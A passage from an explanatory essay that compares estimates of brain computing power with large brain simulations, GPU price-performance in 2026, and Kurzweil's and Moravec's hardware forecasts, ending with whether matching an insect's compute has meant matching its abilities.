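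They tested the cerebellum model on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. Its Purkinje cells, which carry signals out of the cerebellum's cortex, changed their firing rates within the ranges recorded in animals. Other cells matched less well. At rest, the model's Golgi cells spiked 0.1 times per second, compared with 2 to 25 in rodents. The real cerebellum also adjusts this reflex through experience, which the model couldn't do because its synapses were fixed.

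*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes the same platform under an earlier name. A simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons spiked about 7 times per second on average, and 119 seconds when they spiked 30 times per second. If that trend continued down to one spike per second, which is closer to Lennie's energy-based rates, a simulated second would still take about 50 seconds. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from work the computers do regardless of how often neurons spike.

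No human connectome exists, so Lu and colleagues inferred the connections between regions from scans of one team member's brain and filled in the individual synapses at random. They then adjusted a smaller version of the model, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, until its simulated brain-scan signals matched the real ones, reaching an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. Because they tuned the model to those same signals, this correlation is weak evidence that it works like a brain. In a picture-rating task, they fitted only the region that receives visual input, and the average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53.

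| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Cell model | Hardware | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain, Wang and colleagues | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁷, after merging | Integrate-and-fire | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.05 in the sugar test, 1.75 at 10 spikes per second |
| Mouse cortex, University of Electro-Communications | 9 × 10⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | Hundreds of compartments | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 |
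| Human-scale cerebellum, Yamaura and colleagues | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 5.4 × 10¹² | Integrate-and-fire | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Human-scale brain, Lu and colleagues | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10¹³ | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |

Newer simulations have reached the low end of the human synapse range. CerebroSim has 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and runs on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Feng and colleagues summarise its performance as 24.44 petaFLOP/s rather than as a multiple of real time. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has scaled up a spiking network to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex.

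These networks resemble a human brain mainly in size. CerebroSim, for example, uses random synaptic weights and delays, and Feng and colleagues left out learning because biologists don't know enough to set learning rules for a whole brain. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, whom Tangermann quotes, accepts that people can build brain-sized simulations but says "we can't make simulations of the brain."

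### What 578 seconds on the K computer implies

The K computer's peak speed was 11.3 petaFLOP/s. A machine that ran the cerebellum model in real time, using the same software at the same efficiency, would need 578 times as much:

11.3 × 10¹⁵ × 578 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

This is 65 times the top of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain. But it is the peak speed of a machine like K, and the model needs far less arithmetic than that.

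The program spent 150 of the 578 seconds on neurons, 225 on synapses and 202 on communication between nodes. Leaving out communication reduces the figure from 6.5 × 10¹⁸ to 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Even during the other 375 seconds, the processors did far fewer operations than their peak rate allows. The program updated each of its 68 billion neurons 10,000 times per simulated second, so at 10 FLOPs per update the neurons needed about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Updating all 5.4 trillion synapses just as often, at one FLOP each, would add 5 × 10¹⁶. The total is about a hundredth of 6.5 × 10¹⁸. An event-driven program would skip most of the synapse updates and reduce the total to about a thousandth.

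Software also affects the slowdown. Yamaura and colleagues mention two cortex simulations on the same computer. One simulated 16.8 trillion synapses and took about 800 seconds per simulated second. The other simulated 24.5 trillion synapses with different software and fewer nodes, and took 322 seconds per simulated second.

Measured performance, where available, is better evidence than peak speed. CerebroSim ran at 24.44 petaFLOP/s, about 1.1 per cent of the 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s combined peak of its 18,432 nodes. The mouse cortex run used less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's rated 442 petaFLOP/s. Even measured performance can overstate what a brain needs, because it includes every operation the program does, useful or not.

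### The memory wall

The processors in these machines spend most of their time waiting for data. When a spike arrives at a simulated synapse, the program fetches the synapse's weight, delay and the address of the receiving neuron, then does one addition. The next synapse it needs may be elsewhere in memory or on another node.

LineShine shows how much this matters. Each node has a peak of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, can read 8 × 10¹² bytes per second from its fastest memory, and holds 576 gigabytes in total. Suppose a network has 10¹⁴ synapses that each take 8 bytes and receive one spike per second. Counting only the work at the synapses, it needs:

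| Resource | Needed | One node provides | Nodes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth (data read per second) | 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes per second | 8 × 10¹² bytes per second | 100 |
| Memory capacity | 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 5.8 × 10¹¹ bytes | 1,400 |

CerebroSim needs at least 4,608 nodes just to hold its 100 trillion synapses and everything else it stores, although one node could do the synaptic work of a human brain if FLOP/s were the only limit.

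CerebroSim can save memory as Izhikevich's program did, by regenerating synapses from a random-number formula instead of storing them. In a test on part of the network, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. But a formula can't reproduce synaptic weights that have changed with experience. Leaving out learning, as the fly simulation on Loihi 2 also did, makes a working brain look easier to simulate than it would be.

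Communication between nodes wastes capacity too. CerebroSim's messages average 357 bytes, while network links typically approach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that sending the messages one by one would use only about 4.4 per cent of a link's bandwidth, so their program bundles them.

Peak arithmetic on chips has grown by a factor of about 3 every two years, compared with 1.6 for memory bandwidth and 1.4 for the bandwidth of connections between chips. At these rates, a hundredfold gain takes about 8 years in arithmetic, 20 in memory bandwidth and 27 in connections. If brain simulations are limited by memory, a forecast of their arrival based only on FLOP/s will be much too early.

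Simulations run much faster when the data is kept next to the processors. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. It ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four Graphcore chips, which give every core its own fast memory. The best GPU result they list is about 3.7 times faster than real time. Neuron updates took the smallest share of the running time. Doubling the number of chips doubled the available arithmetic but slowed the simulation to, at best, 15.6 times faster than real time.

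The memory wall matters less if a chip can use any method to match what a brain does. Artificial neural networks often apply each weight to many inputs at once, which lets them do far more arithmetic for each byte they fetch from memory. A spiking simulation of a single brain can't reuse weights this way, because each spike requires it to fetch a different set of synapses.

### The worm as a test case

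Computing power does not seem to have been the main obstacle to simulating a brain. If it were, researchers should have succeeded first with *C. elegans*, whose nervous system was mapped in 1986 and has only 302 neurons and roughly 6,700 synapses. Simulating every neuron as a Hodgkin–Huxley cell, at 1.2 × 10⁶ FLOP/s each, would take about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. By Moravec's account, research robots had computers of about 500 MIPS by 1998, which was roughly fast enough.

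Existing chips have enough computing power to simulate the worm in much more biological detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's metabolome-level model, which follows the concentrations of small molecules, needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain. Scaling that down by number of synapses gives about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the worm, or the rated speed of one to ten V100s. Yet even the worm models with simulated bodies that Zanichelli and colleagues describe reproduce only basic behaviours.

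Researchers lack data about how the worm's neurons affect each other. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings in which the wiring map alone poorly predicted how activity spread, partly because neurons also signal chemically outside their synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once and usually miss fast changes. Many different model settings can fit such data equally well.

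Special hardware doesn't remove this problem. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) notes that earlier worm simulations on neuromorphic chips left out some of the worm's 302 neurons, even though 12 Loihi 2 chips can hold a fly model of 140,000 neurons. The worm's neurons mostly signal without spikes, so they are poorly suited to chips designed around spikes.

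Progress on simulating the worm may also have been slow because so few people have worked on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind. A larger effort might have produced a convincing simulation years ago, on the computers of the time.

The same shortage of data affects the larger models. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain simulations from 0 to 3 on ten measures, and none scored highly on all ten. Until a simulation reproduces its animal's behaviour, including learning, researchers can't remove details step by step to find out which ones the brain needs, and so how many operations per second are enough. This approach would be easiest to try with the worm.

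## Pricing the chip and putting it on the same chart as brains

The price of hardware that matches a brain is the brain's estimated FLOP/s divided by the FLOP/s that a dollar buys. The second number is more certain than the first, but less certain than the dots on the charts make it look. In 2026, the same graphics card gives from 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per $1,000, depending on the number format, how its maker counts operations, and whether one uses its launch price or its current price.

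### Rated speed and number format

The card is the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* gives its speed as 104.8 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, 1,676 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 3,352 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The two larger figures almost certainly assume sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip half the multiplications in a neural network if half the weights are zeros in a regular pattern. The same article gives 1,321 trillion at 8 bits for the older RTX 4090, which a commenter on the blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) lists as that card's sparse rating, beside 661 trillion for ordinary, or dense, arithmetic. There is no reason to expect a brain's synapses to follow such a pattern, so the dense ratings are the fair comparison. For the RTX 5090 they are about 838 trillion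 at 8 bits and 1,676 trillion at 4 bits.

The card cost $1,999 at launch. By mid-November 2026 it sold for close to $7,000, according to Engadget's *Whether it's Black Friday or a CEO scandal*, because AI data centres had taken much of the memory that graphics cards need.

Blackwell Ultra is the natural choice for a data-centre chip. Nvidia sells it as the B300, or as the GB300 when it comes with Nvidia's own CPUs, and rates it at 15 × 10¹⁵ dense FLOP/s in a 4-bit format. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* (Lynskey) lists speeds in three formats for the B200, a slightly older related chip.

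| Format | Possible values, at most | RTX 5090, FLOP/s | RTX 5090, FLOP/s per $1,000 at $7,000 | B200, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4.3 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | – |
| 16-bit | 65,536 | – | – | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ |
| 8-bit | 256 | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4-bit | 16 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁵ |

Going from 32 bits to 4 raises the RTX 5090 sixteenfold on the chart, although the card hasn't changed.

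Mixing formats can reverse a comparison. A table in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists the RTX 4090's 32-bit speed, 82.58 trillion FLOP/s, as its 8-bit speed. For the H100, an older data-centre chip, the table uses the sparse 8-bit rating. The H100 then seems to give 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as the RTX 4090. With dense 8-bit ratings for both, the RTX 4090 gives about six times as much as the H100.

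### How many bits a synapse needs

The right format depends on what the program has to store. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues examined pairs of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that connect the same axon to the same dendrite. The two synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how precisely the tissue controls it. Paired synapses were nearly the same size, while sizes in the whole sample varied about sixtyfold. A synapse can therefore have about 26 distinguishable sizes, which is 4.7 bits of information (2^4.7 ≈ 26).

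A 4-bit number is slightly too small for this, and an 8-bit number is more than enough. If synapse size is a good guide to synapse strength, it is reasonable to use the RTX 5090's 8-bit rating when comparing it with a brain, and the 32-bit rating understates its computing power by a factor of eight.

The evidence covers only the stored weight, and the voltage that the weight contributes to may need about ten bits. Chips can handle this by multiplying short numbers and adding the results in a longer format. Learning is harder to fit into 8 bits, because a rule that changes a weight by a thousandth at a time has no effect if the next available value is a hundredth away.

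### Rated speed and achieved speed

All these ratings are for peak performance. If an AI program runs a chip at 40 per cent of its peak, each useful operation costs 2.5 times as much as it would at peak. Brain simulations run much further below peak. At CerebroSim's 1.1 per cent, each operation would cost about 90 times as much as at peak.

An estimate for running a spiking model should include this penalty in full, but if any method is acceptable, the chip may be as efficient as it is with ordinary AI software. Charts of computing per $1,000 rarely make either correction.

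### The chip, the server and the building

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* that buyers paid $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. It also finds that a GB300 gives 2.33 times as much performance per dollar. At the two chips' rated speeds, that implies a price of about $42,000 for the GB300.

The chip price covers only the chip and the module that carries it. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) reports that analysts put a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips at about $4 million, or about $56,000 per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gives about $600,000 for a "B300 rack", which can't be the same product and is probably a server with eight chips, at $75,000 each.

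Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion, including land, power supply, cooling and computers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. That is $50 per watt. A B200 draws 1,000 watts, so each one would account for at least $50,000 of that cost, or $100,000 if the networks, cooling and other equipment use as much power as the chip.

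At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1,000-watt chip that runs all year uses $876 worth of electricity, so five years of power cost about a tenth as much as a GB300. A whole system costs perhaps two or three times as much as the chip, which is a small difference compared with the range of any estimate of a brain's computing power.

### Buying and renting

Using rental prices avoids having to decide which costs to include, because the owner has already paid for the server and the building. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices per chip of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 on 28 November. AIMultiple's *GPU index* gives lower median prices for November, $7.99 for the B200 and $9.32 for the B300, and lists the RTX 5090 at $0.72.

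Faster chips don't always cost more to rent. In the same index, the V100 that Carlsmith used as a yardstick in 2020 rents for $0.99 an hour, more than the much faster RTX 5090. Advertised rents can also exceed what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rent of $3.53 an hour for the H100 in one week in October, compared with $2.74 in transactions.

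A B300 rented out at $10.85 an hour all year would earn about $95,000, more than twice the price of the chip. Such rents reflect a shortage rather than the cost of providing the machine. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* describes rents rising since January 2026 by 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive, although hardware normally loses value with age.

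The price also depends on the size of the order. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract prices for B300 and GB300 chips fell 10 per cent in November, but also quotes Elon Musk as saying that large blocks of chips with fast networks were still getting more expensive. A neural network the size of a human brain would need such a block.

### What a fly, a mouse and a human brain cost

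The table below shows the price of matching each brain's computing power at the low, middle and high mechanistic estimates, which allow for learning. The middle estimate is Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human, and the midpoint between the low and high estimates on a logarithmic scale for the fly and the mouse. Purchase prices are based on RTX 5090 cards at $7,000 each, counting fractions of a card. Rental prices are based on B200 chips at $9.52 an hour, using 8-bit arithmetic. All prices assume the chips run at peak speed.

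| Brain and estimate | FLOP/s | Purchase, 32-bit | Purchase, 8-bit | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, low | 6 × 10⁷ | under 1 cent | under 1 cent | under 1 cent |
| Fruit fly, middle | 2 × 10¹⁰ | $1.30 | 17 cents | under 1 cent |
| Fruit fly, high | 6 × 10¹² | $400 | $50 | 1 cent |
| Mouse, low | 2 × 10¹⁰ | $1.30 | 17 cents | under 1 cent |
| Mouse, middle | 6 × 10¹² | $400 | $50 | 1 cent |
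| Mouse, high | 2 × 10¹⁵ | $130,000 | $17,000 | $4 |
| Human, low | 10¹³ | $670 | $84 | 2 cents |
| Human, middle | 10¹⁵ | $67,000 | $8,400 | $2 |
| Human, high | 10¹⁷ | $6.7 million | $840,000 | $210 |

Hardware that matches the high estimate for a fly's brain costs as much as hardware that matches the middle estimate for a mouse's. Matching the honeybee's high estimate of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic would cost about $1,200, which is more than it would cost to match the low estimate for a human.

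At CerebroSim's efficiency, every price rises about ninetyfold, so the middle human estimate costs about $760,000 at 8 bits instead of $8,400. The chart's $1,000 also corresponds to a seventh of an RTX 5090, but cards are only sold whole. The nearest whole card to that price is the midrange RTX 5070, which was listed for $839.99 in Tom's Hardware's *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday* (2026), leaving $160 for the rest of the computer.

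Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, made the same kind of calculation eleven years earlier and got a range of $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour for a human brain. The low figure came from Moravec's estimate and the high one from Sandberg and Bostrom's model of the brain's small molecules. Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second came to $1,000 an hour. Renting that much computing power now costs about $42 an hour on B200 chips at 16-bit precision, or about $7 an hour on B300 chips at 4-bit precision.

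Grace assumed that prices would keep falling tenfold about every four years, which would have made 10¹⁶ FLOP/s about 800 times cheaper by now. The 16-bit price has fallen only 24-fold, halving roughly every two and a half years. The 4-bit price has fallen about 140-fold, but much of the extra fall comes from using lower-precision numbers.

### How fast price-performance has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for graphics processors used in machine learning. A tenfold gain takes 8.17 years at the slower rate and 6.86 years at the faster one.

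Its newer series avoids the format problem by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. Measured this way, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49 per cent a year, which means doubling every 1.7 years (90 per cent interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years).

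That average combines growth of only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 with close to a doubling every year afterwards, as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison also gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched nine years earlier, in 2016.

The series has two further weaknesses. It prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. It also stops at the end of 2025, just before prices began to rise. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) takes the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries and finds that prices rose 35 per cent in the three months to the end of October. One-year rental contracts for the H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according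 to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

At $7,000, an RTX 5090 gives 29 per cent of the 32-bit speed per dollar that an RTX 4090 gave at its $1,600 list price. Published series may not show this drop. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, was last updated in October 2025. The shortage may pass, but for now the dots are lower on the chart.

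### Kurzweil's formula

Kurzweil's curve comes from a short mathematical model and a fit to historical data. The version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, starts from two assumptions. The power of computers per unit of cost, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build them, W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V:

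V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil then adds N, the money people spend on computing, and assumes it also grows exponentially. Knowledge now grows at the rate c₂NV, and the solution is a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The model doesn't supply the numbers. Kurzweil fitted those to twentieth-century machines:

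calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40 ÷ 6.00)^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11.00)

For 1900, the power (year − 1900) ÷ 100 is zero, so the bracket equals 1 and the result is 10^(6 − 11), or 10⁻⁵ calculations per second. At that rate, a thousand dollars bought one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the result is 10^(20.4 − 11), or about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second. The first term in the exponent rises from 6 to 20.4 over the century, and the formula multiplies it by the same factor over the next.

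| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 2001 | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2010 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.9 years |

In the model, the growth rate is proportional to N, so doubling spending on computing should make price-performance improve twice as fast. Epoch AI's figures show quarterly spending on AI chips rising from about $4 billion to $60 billion between early 2023 and late 2025, a sixteenfold increase, but the rate of improvement did not rise by anywhere near that much. AI chips are only part of all computing, so this isn't a decisive test, but it doesn't support the idea that the doubling time shortens in proportion to spending.

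### Where the animals go on the curve

Kurzweil put the human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2001 and at 10¹⁶ in 2005. Both times he gave 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy that much, because a factor of two is less than a year's growth on his curve. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he gave an earlier date, writing that a $1,000 computer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second "by around 2020". His formula gives only 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for 2020, about an eighteenth of that.

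The insect label sits at 2001, according to Piekniewski, and the formula gives 4.5 × 10⁹ for that year. This is a defensible figure for a fruit fly, since it is three times the figure for the simplest whole-brain model and well inside the fly's range.

Kurzweil gives no date for the mouse, but his human figure can be scaled down to estimate one. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so scaling by synapse count gives 10¹³ and a date of 2013. Scaling by brain mass gives 2.7 × 10¹² and 2011. Placing the mouse label at 10¹² would give 2010. All three computing figures are within the mechanistic range for a mouse.

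### The curve beside real machines

Several published figures show how accurate the formula has been since 2000. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the industry was adding one MIPS per $1,000 every day. If speed per dollar was also doubling every year, as he believed, $1,000 bought around 400 to 500 MIPS at that time. Moravec, whom Grace quotes, put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS in 2009. For 2023, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* uses the AMD RX 7600, a $270 graphics card.

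| Year | Kurzweil's formula | Real hardware per $1,000 | Formula too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 4 to 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second | about 10 times |
| 2009 | 6 × 10¹¹ | about 10¹⁰ instructions per second, if a home computer cost $1,000 | 60 times |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32 bits (RX 7600) | 130 times |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 4 bits (RTX 5090) | 460 times |
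| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32 bits (RTX 5090) | 7,000 times |

The formula predicted the RTX 5090's 4-bit figure for 2017 and its 32-bit figure for 2013, so real hardware is nine to thirteen years behind. High prices in 2026 explain only part of the gap, because even at the launch price of $1,999, the 4-bit figure would be 130 times lower than the formula predicts.

Kurzweil's formula still predicts too much computing power after allowing for his switch, from 2000 onwards, to neural-network updates that need less computation. The 4-bit arithmetic in today's chips is a good match for the updates he had in mind. Each update takes two operations, so the RTX 5090 does 1.2 × 10¹⁴ updates per second per $1,000, and the formula is 900 times too high. If we instead divide the formula by 100, the saving he assumed, and compare it with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it is still about 70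 times too high.

Kurzweil's main error was to assume that the doubling time would keep shrinking. A commenter on the 2023 post, a former chip designer, points out that a hundredfold gain in computing per dollar took about 6 years from 1997, then 9 years, then 11. This means computing per dollar doubled every 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years in those periods. If Kurzweil had started from his own figure for 2000 and assumed a doubling every 1.7 years, he would have got 1.4 × 10¹⁴ for late 2026, very close to the RTX 5090's 8-bit figure.

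The post defends the curve by arguing that a trend measured over a few years captures a single technology, which speeds up and then flattens, while the century-long curve also captures the switch to the next technology. Its extrapolation gave about a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with tenfold from ordinary exponential growth. The post calls the RX 7600 essentially on-trend, but Kurzweil's published formula predicted that card's level for 2016. The author fitted a separate line by eye, and on a chart spanning more than twenty orders of magnitude, a dot two orders too low can still look close to the line.

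Other updates extend the trend line by switching to different kinds of machine. *122 years of Moore's law* (2021), published on steve.blog by the investor Steve Jurvetson, moves from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and then to chips built only for neural networks. Jurvetson prefers to measure computation per dollar because customers care about it. That is a good reason to let the technology change, but a chip that only multiplies matrices can't do everything the earlier machines on the chart could.

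Competition could plausibly make prices fall faster. Another commenter on the 2023 post cites reports that Nvidia keeps 80 to 90 per cent of what it charges for an H100. If competition removed most of that margin, computing per dollar would rise several times over without any better chips. This would happen only once, though, so it would not change the long-run rate of improvement.

### Moravec's 2020s

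Moravec's 1998 prediction has been much more accurate. He estimated the computing power of a human brain at 100 million MIPS, and predicted that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s and home computers would do so before 2030.

Checking this means converting MIPS to FLOP/s. Grace uses a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to real computers, in millions of FLOP/s:

MFLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

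The conversion gives 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for 100 million MIPS. At 32 bits, the RTX 4090 exceeded this with 5.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, and so did the RX 7600 in 2023, with 8 × 10¹³. If an instruction counts as a whole FLOP, the target rises to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Both cards miss that target at 32 bits, but the RTX 4090 easily exceeds it at 8 bits.

Moravec's hardware forecast came true by about 2023, if a graphics card counts. That condition matters because MIPS measured processors that could do a different operation with every instruction, whereas a graphics card is fast only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once. But Moravec based his estimate on finding edges and motion in images, which suits a graphics card very well. At late-2026 prices, the RTX 5090 drops to half of the 3 × 10¹³ target at 32 bits, so one could argue that, strictly, the forecast no longer holds.

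Moravec lost confidence in his original date. By 2009 he thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which meant 2029 to 2039. His original forecast now looks better than the revision.

Grace questioned the $1,000 threshold that both men used. A computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker who earns $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million to its owner. At $1,000, the computer would cost 16 cents an hour even if it worked only 40 hours a week, far less than any human. For economic value, the relevant date is therefore when a brain's worth of computing costs $1 million, which comes earlier because that price is 1,000 times higher.

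In late 2026, $1 million buys about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in RTX 5090 cards at 8 bits. On paper, that is just above the top of Carlsmith's range for a human brain, but it is below Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a spiking network. They expected $1 million to buy that much by 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, and by 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 prediction was wrong, since $1 million of GB300 chips provides only about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s even at 4 bits.

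### Turning uncertainty into years

A factor of ten takes about 3.3 doublings. The number of years the curve takes to rise from the bottom of a brain's range to the top is therefore the range's width in orders of magnitude, times 3.3, times the doubling time in years.

| Brain | Range, FLOP/s | Orders of magnitude | Years on Kurzweil's formula | Years if doubling takes 1.7 | Years if doubling takes 2.46 |
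|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 6 × 10⁷ to 6 × 10¹² | 5 | 19 | 28 | 41 |
| Mouse | 2 × 10¹⁰ to 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 | 17 | 28 | 41 |
| Human | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 4 | 13 | 23 | 33 |

Piekniewski says the usual defence of the animal labels is that moving them shifts the date by "a year or two". With a doubling every 1.7 years, two years corresponds to a factor of 2.3, and none of the brain estimates is nearly that precise. Even on Kurzweil's formula, where growth is fastest, two years corresponds to a factor of only about five.

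Kurzweil's upper figure for the human brain, 10¹⁹, is a thousand times his main estimate. Using the upper figure delays the year when computing reaches the human level by about eight years, from 2023 to 2031, under his formula. The delay is 17 years at the measured rate and more than 24 at the older rate.

How much a label matters also depends on how much computing $1,000 buys today. In 8-bit arithmetic, $1,000 of RTX 5090 gives 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is above the whole range for the fruit fly. The fruit fly's label could move by five orders of magnitude and $1,000 would still be enough, provided the software can use more than about 5 per cent of the card's peak speed. For the mouse, $1,000 already buys enough for the low and middle estimates, and would buy enough for the high one around 2034 if the speed it buys doubled every 1.7 years.

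For the human brain, the date depends mostly on which estimate of its computing power is used. Matching the low estimate is already affordable, while matching the middle one would become affordable around 2032 and the high one around 2043. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's growth rate alone puts the last date anywhere from 2040 to 2049. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit adds five years to both future dates, and a program that ran only as efficiently as CerebroSim would add eleven.

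## Whether equal computing power has meant equal ability

By estimated computing power, $1,000 of hardware now matches a fruit fly's brain and, on the middle estimate, a mouse's. Forecasters who use the chart usually infer from this that machines can do what the animal does, or soon will be able to.

Piekniewski tests whether equal computing power has meant equal ability by looking at the chart's insect label, which Kurzweil placed at 2001. A bee can fly for miles over unfamiliar terrain, pick out a particular kind of flower, collect nectar and find its way home without GPS, many times a day. A drone with the same abilities would have an obvious military use, since it could carry a grenade for miles, choose a target and fly back. Yet he says the drones in Ukraine were still under remote control in 2024. He concludes that the chart was at least 23 years off and that nobody should expect human-like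 machines before the late 2040s.

### Bees, drones and a $1,000 computer

Military drones are a poor test, because an army may want a person to approve each attack whatever the machine can do. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) cites the Israeli Harpy as a drone with growing autonomy in engaging targets, though most drones still leave critical decisions to people. A drone also has to carry its computer, and a bee's brain weighs only about a milligram. But the objection doesn't depend on drones, since nobody has shown a machine of any kind that does everything a bee does.

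The insect label may have been set at too little computing power. A $1,000 computer in 2001 did 4 to 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second, while simulating a worker bee's 810,000 neurons as integrate-and-fire cells takes about 8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Home computers reached roughly that speed around 2009. On the high estimate for a bee, 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the hardware still costs slightly more than $1,000. Depending on the estimate, affordable computers have been fast enough for about 17 years or are only now getting there, and Piekniewski's argument doesn't establish which.

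Missing software is a better explanation, because programs modelled on insects can do some of what insects do with very little hardware. Opteran, a company that makes such programs, told Fortune (2022) that its navigation software needs only one kilobyte of memory. In *Putting a bug in ML* (2018), a model of the moth's sense of smell learned to read handwritten digits from 1 to 10 examples of each, and it beat the standard machine-learning methods of the time when they were given equally few. Bees also seem to need fewer neurons because they move. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a computer model in which a bee's flight movements shape what it sees, so that very few neurons can recognise complex patterns.

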